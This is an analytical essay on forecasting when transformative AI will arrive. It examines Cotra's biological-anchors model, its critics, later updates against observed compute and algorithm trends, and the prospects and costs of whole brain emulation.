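Nematodes stand in for all animals because there are so many of them. She estimates that all the nematodes alive today together perform about 10^25 FLOP/s, and all humans about 7 × 10^24. For most of evolution, there were far fewer humans or none.

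This anchor is based on the assumption that engineers search no more efficiently than natural selection. Cotra expects them to do better, since animal populations were larger than the search required and survival is a noisy test of intelligence. AlphaStar's training took about 10^23 FLOP, less than the estimate for one second of evolution, and the result was far more capable than the first animals with neurons. She therefore gives a 90% chance that the amount of computation in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough.

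She set most of the weights by working down from that figure. She gives an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount of compute or less would be enough, though she can see how someone might say a third, and she gives 35% to the three anchors that require the least compute. The midpoint falls within the medium-horizon anchor. According to the Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the extreme anchors nearly cancel out, and the date barely changes if one keeps only the middle one. The weight on the evolution anchor, though it sounds outlandish, has little effect on the median date, while the choice of horizon has much more.

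### Finding the year in which the two amounts meet

Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, describes how Cotra projected the three trends. For budgets, Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. She judged that by 2040 a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a transformative project, with perhaps $100 billion going to the final training run. This implies that spending doubles about every two years. She capped spending on one run at 1% of the largest economy's yearly output. For comparison, over five years the Manhattan Project cost a total of about 1.7% of one year's American output, and over its four peak years the Apollo program cost about 3.6%.

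Cotra assumed that the cost of computation halves every two and a half years. She called this the estimate most likely to be knowably wrong, since she had not consulted hardware experts. For algorithms, she relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match one well-known classifier halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. She expected slower progress toward a transformative model, because researchers can't optimize directly for a system that nobody has built. She used halving times of 2 to 3.5 years and capped the total gain at a factor of 100 for the lifetime anchor, 1,000 for the medium-horizon network and 100,000 for evolution.

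A rough calculation for the medium-horizon anchor shows how these numbers produce a date:

- The requirement starts at 3 × 10^34 FLOP. If it halves every two years, it reaches its limit, a thousandth of that amount, by 2040 and stays at 3 × 10^31.
- A dollar buys 10^17 FLOP in 2020. After ten doublings, in 2045, it buys 10^20.
- The American economy produced about $21 trillion in 2020. If it grows 3% a year, 1% of its output in 2045 is about $440 billion, and spending has already reached that cap.

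In 2045, the largest project can therefore buy 4.4 × 10^31 FLOP, slightly more than it needs. It can first buy enough about a year earlier. Cotra's own dates are somewhat later because she assumes that spending grows more slowly as it approaches the cap.

With all the anchors included, Epoch AI reports probabilities of transformative AI of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The probability by 2100 is well below 100% partly because she assumes that transformative AI won't arrive this century if the requirement exceeds every anchor.

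While all three trends continue at the rates she assumed from 2025, effective compute grows about 2.6-fold a year. A tenfold error in the brain estimate changes the neural-network requirement 63-fold, which at that growth rate shifts the date by a little over four years. Once spending reaches its cap and algorithms reach their limit, growth falls to about 1.36-fold a year, and the same error shifts the date by more than 13 years.

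The date depends at least as much on money. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, about similar inputs. Their median answers implied that spending on the largest training run would double every 8.4 years and that the price of computation would halve every 4.1 years. When Hadshar put these answers into the model and left the requirement unchanged, the median date moved from about 2050 to about 2090. She points out that slow trends hardly matter if the requirement is low, since someone may already be able to afford it.

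Strictly speaking, these are dates for when the computation becomes affordable. According to Epoch AI, Cotra thinks the model's estimates of the chance of transformative AI are too high in the near term, because they leave out obstacles such as regulation, and too low in later decades, because researchers will probably have found other routes by then. Karnofsky likewise presents the method as a way to bound the date rather than pinpoint it.

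### The lifetime anchor and its factor of 1,000

A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to grow from a baby to an adult at peak productivity. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s throughout, the total is

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

That is only about ten times what AlphaStar's training took in 2019. At Cotra's price for 2020, it would have cost $10 million.

Cotra does not believe that 10^24 FLOP would have been enough. She raises the median about 1,000-fold, a factor she calls somewhat arbitrary, for four reasons:

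- Existing programs needed far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3's text amounted to about 100 human lifetimes, and AlphaStar's games to about 10,000.
- If a model needs ten times as many operations per second as the brain, it will also be larger and need more data, which raises the training total about 100-fold.
- A comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts, by Paul Christiano, found that human products typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Cotra considers a lifetime of learning to be more like the cost of making a brain than the cost of running one.
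- Babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language, and a machine would have to learn these or get them from its programmers.

The factor brings the median to 10^27 FLOP. Cotra then argues that if so little computation were enough, some rich company would probably have trained a transformative model already, or at least earned a great deal from a lesser one. She therefore rules out anything below the 10^23 FLOP used to train AlphaStar and reduces the probability of amounts up to 10^27. This removes about 30% of the lifetime distribution and raises its median to 10^28.

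Byrnes argued in 2021 that the factor of 1,000 should not apply to an AI that uses the brain's own learning algorithm. The factor corrects for other methods learning less efficiently than the brain, but a program that learns the way the brain does should need about as much experience as a person.

This answers Cotra's strongest reasons. GPT-3 and AlphaStar needed so much data because of how they learn, and a larger network needs disproportionately more data only if it follows the same scaling rule. Christiano's comparison is harder to dismiss, because engineers who understand a natural design may still build a worse version of it. The point about babies also partly holds, because if evolution built knowledge into the newborn brain, programmers would need to supply it in addition to the learning algorithm. They would probably also go through many failed runs before one succeeded, though at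 $10 million each a company could afford hundreds.

The market argument is much weaker here too. It relies on the assumption that companies would have trained the model if they could afford it. But if they did not know the brain's learning algorithm, their failure to use it is not evidence of how much computation it needs. Cotra asks about the methods of 2020 plus a few years of work on them, which excludes an unknown algorithm. She and Byrnes can therefore both be right, because they are describing different machines.

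The factor and the market correction change the date considerably. With them, the lifetime anchor requires 10^28 FLOP, which becomes affordable in about 2028 on the trends described above. Without them, it requires 10^24 FLOP, which a company could have paid for before Cotra finished her report. Training Google's language model PaLM took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022, according to Epoch AI. If the brain performs only 10^14 FLOP/s, Byrnes's later upper bound, a lifetime comes to 10^23 FLOP, no more than it took to train AlphaStar.

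Someone certain that the first transformative AI will learn as the brain does would replace all of Cotra's anchors with this one number. This would move the date when there is enough computation from about 2050 to 2020 or earlier, even though nothing about chips, budgets or the brain's speed has changed. When the AI arrives would then depend on when someone discovers the algorithm, rather than on the three trends.

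### Adding AI that speeds up AI research

In Cotra's model, algorithms and chips improve on a fixed schedule, regardless of what AI can do by then. Tom Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* removes this assumption. In his model, AGI still arrives when effective compute reaches a required amount, but AI systems that are not yet AGI can already do part of the work of improving software and chips.

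According to Open Philanthropy's published summary, Davidson first estimates how far AI's abilities still have to rise, measured in effective compute. He then simulates how quickly they rise, using an economic model of software research, hardware research and spending on training runs. The simulation contains a feedback loop in which a larger training run produces an AI that can do more research tasks, the extra research improves algorithms and chips, and the next run therefore has more effective compute.

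Even partial automation can speed up research. If AI takes over a third of all research tasks at negligible cost, human researchers can concentrate on the rest, and each remaining task gets 1.5 times as much labor. If AI takes over nine tenths, each remaining task gets ten times as much. Most of the gain therefore comes late, when few tasks are left for people. Progress will not speed up by the full factor, because experiments also require computing power.

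According to Astral Codex Ten, this addition moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. Judging by Cotra's numbers, the automation need not be dramatic to have this effect. By the mid-2040s, spending in her model has reached its cap and most algorithms are near their limits, so a decade of progress comes mainly from cheaper chips and amounts to a factor of only about 20. If AI systems provide that factor through their own research, the date becomes ten years earlier.

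Davidson's extension also assumes that researchers will reach AGI by improving and scaling up current AI architectures, not by discovering a new kind. This is why useful research assistants appear before AGI in his framework. If AGI instead requires the brain's learning algorithm, and today's systems can't help find it, the feedback loop improves existing methods without bringing AGI closer. If they can help, the loop still works, but effective compute no longer indicates how near the discovery is.

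Epoch AI released GATE, an economic model of AI automation, in 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that both GATE and Davidson's model use the biological-anchors method to decide how much computation AGI requires. In GATE, this brain-based estimate sets only the amount of effective compute at which AI can do all the work that people do. The time needed to reach that amount depends on how much the simulated economy invests in chips and research, and automation raises that investment by making the economy richer. Because growth in such a model speeds up as AI improves, an error of a given size in the brain estimate changes the forecast date by fewer years than in Cotra's model, where growth slows down.

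## How has the 2020 brain-based forecast held up?

Nobody can yet check Cotra's estimate of how much computation a transformative model needs, because nobody has trained one. Her three trends are easier to check, because Epoch AI has measured how budgets, chip prices and algorithms have changed since 2020.

In *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), John Crox used Epoch's measurements to update Davidson's extension of Cotra's model. Davidson had assumed that effective compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year, close to Cotra's rate. Crox estimated that it actually grew about twelvefold a year.

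### The trends, five years on

| Yearly growth factor | Cotra, after 2025 | Davidson | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.4 | 1.9 | About 2.6 |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3 | Slightly above 1 | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Operations in the largest training run | 1.9 | 1.9 | 4 to 5 |
| Algorithms | 1.2 to 1.4 | 1.3 | 3 |
| Effective compute | Up to 2.6 | 2.5 | About 12 |

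Cotra was close on chip prices. Her 2025 budget of $1 billion for a training run also looks reasonable, since a comment on Crox's report cites an Epoch estimate of $400 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Her slower growth rate applies only to the years after 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten, neither she nor Davidson allowed for longer training runs. A company that trains a model for six months instead of three gets twice the computation from the same chips.

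Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gives the expected total as 3.6-fold a year and the observed total as 10.7-fold, but the first number is a mix-up. Earlier in the same post, 3.6 is the observed growth in physical computation. Multiplying it by a threefold improvement in algorithms gives about 10.7. Crox's totals of 2.5 and 12 are the ones to compare.

The difference matters because these rates compound. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train, so a requirement of 10^35, a little above Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, was twelve orders of magnitude away in 2020. By the earlier formula, the wait is 12 ÷ log10(g) years:

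- At 3.6-fold a year, it is 21.6 years.
- At 10.7-fold, it is 11.7 years.
- At Davidson's 2.5-fold, it is 30.2 years, which ends in 2050.
- At Crox's observed twelvefold, it is 11.1 years, which ends in 2031.

This calculation matches Cotra's median of about 2050 partly by luck, since it ignores her limits on budgets and algorithms. But it shows how a forecaster could choose a sensible requirement and still miss by two decades.

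### Why the algorithm estimate was so low

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. She relied on a 2020 image-classifier study by Hernandez and Brown, which measured how much less training compute newer networks needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012. The compute needed halved every 16 months, which is about 1.7-fold progress a year, and Cotra assumed a slower rate. Threefold progress a year is a halving every seven and a half months, so even the study's original rate would have been much too slow.

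Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019. Alexander reports later research in which the measured speed of progress differed tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers had already found most of the savings, and hard ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* measures the gain from a new method at a given level of capability, so the result can depend on the level chosen. Crox cites David Schneider-Joseph's example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It beats older designs at the size of current models but does worse at small sizes, so someone who tested it only on small networks would record a step backward.

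The observed threefold rate is also uncertain. Some improvements work for only one family of models. Critics also think Epoch's method overstates progress, so Crox's conservative scenario uses a 1.5-fold rate.

Alexander blames the miss almost entirely on algorithms and thinks that correcting this one number would have brought the forecast very close. Crox's figures do not support that for Davidson's model. The twelve orders of magnitude take about 16 years whether we combine Davidson's growth in physical computation with threefold better algorithms or his assumption about algorithms with the observed growth in physical computation. Correcting either error alone therefore gives a date around 2036, so the two had about the same effect on the forecast date.

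### The corrected model and its lower requirement

According to Alexander, Davidson's model gives 2030 when run with Epoch's numbers. The original interactive model predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. In Crox's report, faster growth alone moves this to late 2034, and also cutting the training requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP moves it to late 2028. Crox's scenarios run from 2026 to 2035, which he summarizes with an average of 2030.

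Crox based the new requirement on the AI systems of late 2024 rather than on a brain. He guessed that the best of them could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, weighted by economic value, and estimated that they had used about 10^27 effective FLOP. He then added the distance to full automation, using Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude. Brains affect the requirement only indirectly, because one of the seven considerations behind Davidson's estimate is how animals' behavior varies with brain size.

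So, unlike Cotra's forecast, "about 2030" starts from what existing AI can do and assumes that more of the same will automate everything else. Crox supports his starting point of 2.5% with METR tests in which late-2024 models matched human researchers who had worked for about four hours on machine-learning problems. But he admits that the figure is hard to ground in evidence and that a true value of 0.25% or 15% would shift the result substantially. His aggressive scenario, in which AI can do every task by the end of 2026, has little time left to come true.

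In 2022 Cotra also moved her own median forecast from 2050 to about 2040, with a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Her main reason was that AI able to automate AI research would soon become transformative, even if it could not do other science at first. She had also found that computation in 2020 was almost ten times cheaper than she had assumed.

In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. She gave a 5% chance that AI would beat the best human expert in every field. She also expected METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI completes with a 50% success rate, to reach 24 hours by December.

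A model released in February had already been measured at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours. She kept her estimate of a 10% chance of full automation in 2026 but thought it much more likely within three to five years. These numbers aren't directly comparable to her old median of 2050, which was for AI that transforms the whole economy.

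### Did the critics see the error coming?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the method itself in 2021, arguing that brains and computers use their operations so differently that the number a brain performs is a poor guide to the number a computer would need. He also expected some new way of building AI to make the calculation irrelevant.

The uneven abilities of recent models support his first point. Llama 3.1, a large language model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, about 1/700 as many as Cotra's brain-sized network. Models of that generation could match what an expert programmer does in several hours. Yet at the start of 2026 Cotra judged that AI without special help still couldn't play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. A system with such uneven abilities doesn't correspond to any single brain size. Size is therefore a poor guide to what smaller models can do, though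 this doesn't refute Cotra's estimate for a model that can do everything.

His second point is harder to judge. Alexander sees no paradigm shift up to early 2026, since larger training runs kept producing better models at a fairly predictable rate. He treats test-time compute, which lets a model reason at length before it answers, as a small change in that trend. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* counts it as the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. Earlier GPT models had each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 used less than ten times as much as GPT-4. Much of its improvement therefore came from something Cotra's model doesn't measure. A commenter replied that long reasoning gave perhaps two years of progress at low cost, but then becomes more expensive than hiring people. Test-time compute did weaken the link between training compute and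 ability, but it runs on the same kind of network, whereas Yudkowsky had predicted something that would replace the calculation altogether.

Yudkowsky also argued that the date should be earlier than Cotra's because either deep learning would pay off before the 2050s or researchers would probably find something better first. An earlier date now looks right, though so far because deep learning has improved faster than forecast, not because anyone has replaced it.

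*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* adds that random errors partly cancel when an estimate multiplies several numbers. If five numbers are each off by a factor of two in a random direction, the result is typically off by a factor of 2^√5, or a little under five. The errors don't cancel this way if one number is wildly wrong or if they all point in the same direction, as they did for Cotra's trends. The essay also treats the nematode calculation as a warning that her anchors no longer reflected reality. The date barely depends on that anchor, so this is more a criticism of her judgment than of the forecast.

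The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the whole model was essentially Moore's law, the long-running trend toward cheaper and denser chips, because any requirement eventually becomes affordable if chips keep improving for long enough. But chip prices turned out to be one of Cotra's better inputs. Nostalgebraist was closer to right in a passing remark that the algorithm forecast rested on a single paper about image classifiers, and that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses.

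Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, objected that Cotra used fixed values for chip prices and algorithms where she needed probability distributions. In the earlier calculation, with the requirement fixed at 10^35, raising the growth rate from 2.5-fold to twelvefold moves the date from 2050 to 2031. Cotra's model allowed for great uncertainty about the requirement but hardly any about growth, so its distribution was too narrow, especially for early dates. It gave transformative AI about an 8% chance of arriving by 2030. Its arrival by then would not prove the figure wrong, since events with an 8% chance do happen, but Hobbhahn identified the flaw before the outcome was known. He also correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, though he had two more years of data.

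A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected instead that social pressure had led to a respectable-sounding date, and that Cotra would have adjusted some other number if the algorithm estimate had been right. Alexander answered that she had almost no other study to use. The commenter pointed out that her 2022 revision changed about five other things, all of which a reasonable modeler could have chosen in 2020. This shows that she could have reached an earlier date, but not why she didn't.

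### Bounds instead of a date

Karnofsky accepted most of these weaknesses in advance. His *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that Yudkowsky mostly attacks assumptions the report does not make. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), he agreed that nobody was likely to build transformative AI by brute trial and error on long tasks, as the model assumes. He expected useful narrow systems to attract money and data and to broaden step by step instead. Unlike a climate model, which is meant to include every major influence on temperature, Cotra's model leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter.

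He used it to decide which probabilities he could take seriously:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's estimate | Range he found defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

The case for 2060 was that by then companies could afford almost any training run the method calls for, and researchers would have had forty years to solve everything else. Faster growth in computation strengthens this argument, so his lower bounds have held up well.

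Karnofsky's rough upper bound of 50% for the probability of transformative AI by 2036 has not held up. He thought higher probabilities were hard to justify, partly because fifteen years seemed too short to assemble the right training data and partly because long-horizon training would cost too much. By early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, models based on computation and prediction markets both gave central estimates in the 2030s. Crox's average of 2030 implies a probability for 2036 well above Karnofsky's bound. Because his method leaves out important factors, its bounds can be wrong too.

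### Ten steps to less than 1%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also start from the brain's computation but reach almost the opposite conclusion. In 2023 they listed ten things that must all happen for AI to do nearly all valuable work for under $25 an hour by 2043. They gave each one a probability that assumes those above it have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
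| A way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| A huge expansion of chip and power production | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer. The method is valid only if every step is necessary and every probability is fully conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. They believe their forecast meets both conditions, and they did adjust for dependence between steps, for example by raising the risks of war and regulation because AGI would frighten governments.

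However, these steps share causes, and it is easy to underestimate how much that matters. Ten independent steps that each have a 60% chance will all succeed 0.6% of the time, but if they all depend on the same underlying fact, they will all succeed 60% of the time. If people have invented algorithms for AGI, they have probably also learned a lot about training them, and they have AI to help design robots. Developers may also find ways around a step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worry that many skills take people years of practice and feedback, but an AI can learn some of them from records of people's work, and developers can copy whatever one system has learned.

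The paper's high estimate of the brain's computation affects two steps. At 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, an AI worker is expensive to run and the world needs far more chips. With Carlsmith's 10^15, both problems nearly disappear. If each of the two steps had a 90% chance, the product of all the probabilities would rise elevenfold to 4.4%, and dropping the requirement for robots would bring it to about 7%. The remaining gap with forecasts near 2030 comes mostly from the first two steps and the five possible derailments, which Cotra's model leaves out.

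### What the date can reveal about the brain comparison

If transformative AI arrives in 2031, the date would match the medium-horizon anchor combined with the growth observed up to 2025. It would also match many other combinations of requirement and growth rate. Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts would be closer than Cotra's, even though their cruder method ignored the compute needed for training.

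A late arrival of transformative AI would be just as hard to interpret, because war or regulation could delay a system that companies could already afford to train. The brain-based estimate of the computation needed for training might still be right.

The amount of effective compute in use when AI reaches the milestone would be better evidence, and some evidence of this kind is already available. By Crox's estimate, the best systems of 2024 used about 10^27 effective FLOP, measured against 2022 algorithms. Assuming threefold progress a year, that is about 10^28 measured against 2020 algorithms, which is the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor. No transformative AI followed, which counts against the lifetime anchor for present methods, though Cotra gave it only 5% weight. It doesn't count against Byrnes's version, which depends on a learning algorithm that nobody has yet.

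If effective compute has kept growing twelvefold a year, the largest training runs will pass the short-horizon median of 10^31 in 2027 and the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34 around 2031. Cotra's horizon is how much experience each training example must contain, whereas METR measures how long a task AI can complete. Alexander thinks METR's results have already ruled out the shortest horizon, because AI has mastered tasks that take people seconds and is still not AGI. But if a model trained mostly on short examples can do a day's work, that is evidence for a short horizon.

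Even if the observed compute matched one of the anchors, that would only modestly support the brain comparison. The anchors' medians run from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, so almost any plausible outcome would fall near one of them. The support would be stronger if the same formula, with the horizon fixed in advance, also predicted when AI would acquire several lesser abilities.

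## When could a human brain be copied into software?

Cotra and others used the brain's computation to estimate how large a network developers would have to train. People building a whole brain emulation could skip most of that training, because the person whose brain they copy has already done the learning. They would need both a scan of that brain's wiring and the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change with experience. The scan is like a language model's trained weights, and the rules are like the program that runs and updates them.

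They would also need a large enough computer. An emulation therefore arrives when the slowest of three projects finishes:

date of emulation = latest of (scan, rules, computer).

This is why forecasters predict brain emulation from an engineering roadmap rather than from trends in AI. A better language model brings emulation closer only if it speeds up laboratory work. Sarma and colleagues note that emulation has clearer milestones than AI, such as scanning resolution and simulation speed.

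Brain data collection is also advancing far more slowly than AI. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed progress since the first detailed roadmap of 2008. Its summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), identifies experimental data as the main obstacle, ahead of hardware and algorithms, and estimates that the capacity to collect it grows about fivefold per decade. AI's effective compute, which grows twelvefold a year, increases fivefold in about eight months.

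### Scanning the wiring

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and, by a common estimate, 170 trillion synapses. Some of the fibers connecting neurons are 50 nanometers wide, so tracing them requires a scan made up of cubes, or voxels, about 10 nanometers on a side.

The established method works only on dead tissue. Technicians fix the brain with chemicals, cut it into sections tens of nanometers thick and photograph each section with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from one image to the next. The fastest microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and, allowing for downtime, cover 100 to 200 million voxels per second. At the higher speed, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimeters would take

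5 × 10^17 voxels ÷ (2 × 10^8 voxels per second) = 2.5 × 10^9 seconds, or about 80 years,

on one microscope, or four years on twenty. This is a calculation, since nobody has yet scanned a whole mouse brain in such detail. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so it would take about 190,000 microscope-years. To finish in ten years, a project would need 19,000 of these microscopes at the higher speed and 38,000 at the lower one. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000. A single advanced instrument costs between $500,000 and $10 million.

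Expansion microscopy may be cheaper than electron microscopy. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water, stretching the tissue evenly until an ordinary light microscope can distinguish the synapses. The most complete demonstration, a method called LICONN, enlarged mouse tissue about 16-fold in each direction and imaged 0.001 cubic millimeters of tissue, measured before expansion, in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope could image about 1.3 cubic millimeters a year, so a human brain would take roughly 900,000 microscope-years, nearly five times as many as with electron microscopes.

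But LICONN used a standard microscope that nobody had optimized for speed. Another system, ExA-SPIM, records voxels about 56 times as fast and costs $175,000 to $250,000, though its images are too coarse to trace every neuron. If engineers combined its speed with LICONN's detail, the total imaging time would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years. They would also have to handle about five cubic meters of gel, the volume of a human brain enlarged 16-fold in each direction.

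Light microscopes can also reveal some of the molecules in a synapse, which help determine how strongly it acts. An electron microscope shows the synapse's shape but very little about its molecules. In expanded tissue, technicians can attach glowing labels to particular proteins. One group has imaged more than 20 proteins in the same mouse specimen this way, though each round of labeling and imaging adds to the work.

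Tracing the neurons has so far cost more than photographing them. In one cubic millimeter of human cortex, experts needed more than 3.5 hours per neuron to correct the tracing software's mistakes. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) reports that PATHFINDER, a newer program from Google, reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. That would still leave almost 4 billion hours, or about a year's work for two million people. A human scan therefore depends on automating this step almost completely, and this is the step where better AI helps most.

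### Learning the rules

A wiring diagram shows which neurons touch, but not how they affect each other. Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, in 1986. To test how well the wiring predicts signaling, Randi and colleagues stimulated individual neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance.

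Recording a living brain could supply some of the missing information. Researchers can now follow about a million neurons in a mouse at once. Schons puts the best optical recordings at 20 measurements per neuron per second. He estimates that a full human recording would need 200 for each of 86 billion neurons, or about 860,000 times as much data. If recording capacity grew fivefold per decade, reaching that level would take about 85 years. Light also scatters in brain tissue, which limits detailed imaging to a depth of little more than a millimeter. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever record every neuron in a human brain. They propose to learn how structure determines activity in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and to apply the results to scans of larger brains.

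Learning is even harder to measure. A signal passes between neurons in milliseconds, but synapses become stronger or weaker over minutes, and new connections grow over days or weeks. To find the rules for these changes, researchers would have to observe the same synapses repeatedly in a living brain, but the scanning methods that show every synapse destroy the tissue and give only a single snapshot. Most modelers therefore fix the strength of each connection and simulate only the fast signals, which is good enough for an experiment that lasts a few seconds.

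A human emulation built this way might answer a question but could not form lasting memories, like a language model with fixed weights. Whether an emulation has to learn also affects what counts as success. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, which summarizes the final version of the review, requires a "minimal brain emulation" to have nearly all the neurons, accurate wiring, different cell types and realistic timing. It does not list learning, but Schons says any viable emulation must be able to learn. Someone could therefore announce the first fly emulation years before a simulated fly can learn.

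### What existing simulations can do

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | What a leading simulation reproduced | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | All | Zigzag crawling toward a chemical | More than half the neurons, learning |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | All | Which neurons respond in feeding and grooming | Background activity, a body, learning |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | Responses of visual cortex to moving stripes | Measured wiring, the rest of the brain |
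| Human | 86 billion | Less than 0.0001% of the brain | Brain-scan signals averaged over many neurons | Measured wiring, real-time speed, learning |

BAAIWorm, the worm simulation by Zhao and colleagues (2024), connects 136 detailed neurons to a body with 96 muscles in a simulated fluid. The modelers checked only five of the neurons against direct electrical measurements and adjusted the connections until the network's overall activity resembled recordings. Critics often ask why nobody has emulated a worm forty years after biologists mapped its wiring. Schons answers that a wiring map alone isn't enough, and that a crawling worm twists so much that researchers have recorded less than a third of its neurons. Simeon and colleagues left out the biological detail and trained ordinary neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks predicted activity up to about 20 seconds ahead, and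 would need data from roughly 8,400 worms to reach about two minutes.

Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated more than 127,000 fruit fly neurons with their measured connections, adjusting only one number, the overall strength of a synapse. Activating the simulated neurons that taste sugar also activated the neurons that extend the fly's feeding tube. The model's predictions matched experiments on real flies in 91% of 164 cases. This is the best evidence so far that wiring explains much of what a brain does. But the tests concerned circuits that biologists already understood well, and the rest of the simulated brain stayed silent.

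Vaxenburg and colleagues built a simulated fly that walks and flies convincingly, but an ordinary artificial neural network controls it. The NeuroMechFly team partly combined the two approaches by connecting a wiring-based model of the fly's visual system to a simulated body. No project in the review had yet used a model of a whole fly brain to control a realistic body.

The zebrafish larva may provide a better test because its brain is transparent. Researchers recorded about 70,000 of one larva's roughly 100,000 neurons for two hours and then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. They expected to finish its wiring diagram in 2026. Modelers could then check whether the structure of an individual brain predicts its activity, as emulating a person would require.

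Models of the mouse brain cover only parts of it. Billeh and colleagues simulated about 230,000 neurons of visual cortex, 52,000 of them in detail, and inferred the connections from statistics. Lu and colleagues at Fudan University built the largest human simulation, which has 86 billion simplified neurons but even less measured wiring. They estimated the connections from brain scans a million times too coarse to show a single cell. The simulation ran on about 14,000 graphics chips, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. It shows that computers can handle the number of neurons in a human brain, but it is almost no evidence of how close anyone is to copying one.

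### What an emulation would cost to run

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale simulation needs about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. That computing speed is 10,000 times the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith estimates for doing the brain's tasks. A standard simulation recalculates every neuron and synapse at each small time step, even though most are silent, whereas Carlsmith mainly counted the signals that arrive. The same kind of gap appears in Byrnes's example of a pocket calculator, which takes far more computation to simulate than to replace.

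Schons estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 graphics chips. At the $2.50 an hour that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed for an H100, it would cost $50,000 an hour. Memory alone would require a similar number of chips, since holding 1 to 3 petabytes would take 12,500 to 37,500 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. The chips would also lose time waiting for data from one another, so the emulation might not run as fast as a living brain. Programmers could save a great deal of computation by updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it.

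The cost of running an emulation would have to fall 2,000-fold to reach Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's target of $25 an hour. If computation per dollar keeps improving 1.35- to 1.6-fold a year, as it has recently, this will take 16 to 25 years, until about 2042 to 2051. Most forecasts put the first scan of a human brain no earlier than that, so the price of computing is unlikely to delay emulation. But emulations would compete poorly with AI models, because the chips needed to run one emulation could instead run thousands of copies of a model that fits on a few chips. An AI company also has no reason to reproduce the parts of a brain that control breathing or digestion.

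### The forecasts and their methods

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published the first detailed roadmap for brain emulation in 2008. They divided the problem into scanning the brain, turning the scan into a working model, and having enough computing power to run it. They stressed that the date of the first emulation depends on how much biological detail it must include, which researchers still do not know.

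*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) turned this kind of roadmap into a probability distribution over dates. The model picks random values for the required computation, funding, progress in scanning and progress in neuroscience, taking into account how they affect each other. It then calculates the resulting date and repeats the process many times. It gave about even odds of an emulation by 2064, assuming that emulation is feasible. The 2064 date comes from this model, not from the 2008 roadmap that Sarma and colleagues credit.

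In Sandberg's runs where emulation came early, a fairly crude model of the brain was usually enough. Computing power was more likely to be the problem in runs where it came late. The last missing technology differed from run to run, so a breakthrough in any one technology would often leave the date unchanged. Such forecasts tend to give late dates because emulation needs all the technologies to be ready. For example, if the scan, the rules and the computer each have an independent 50% chance of being ready by 2045, the chance that all three are ready by then is only 12.5%.

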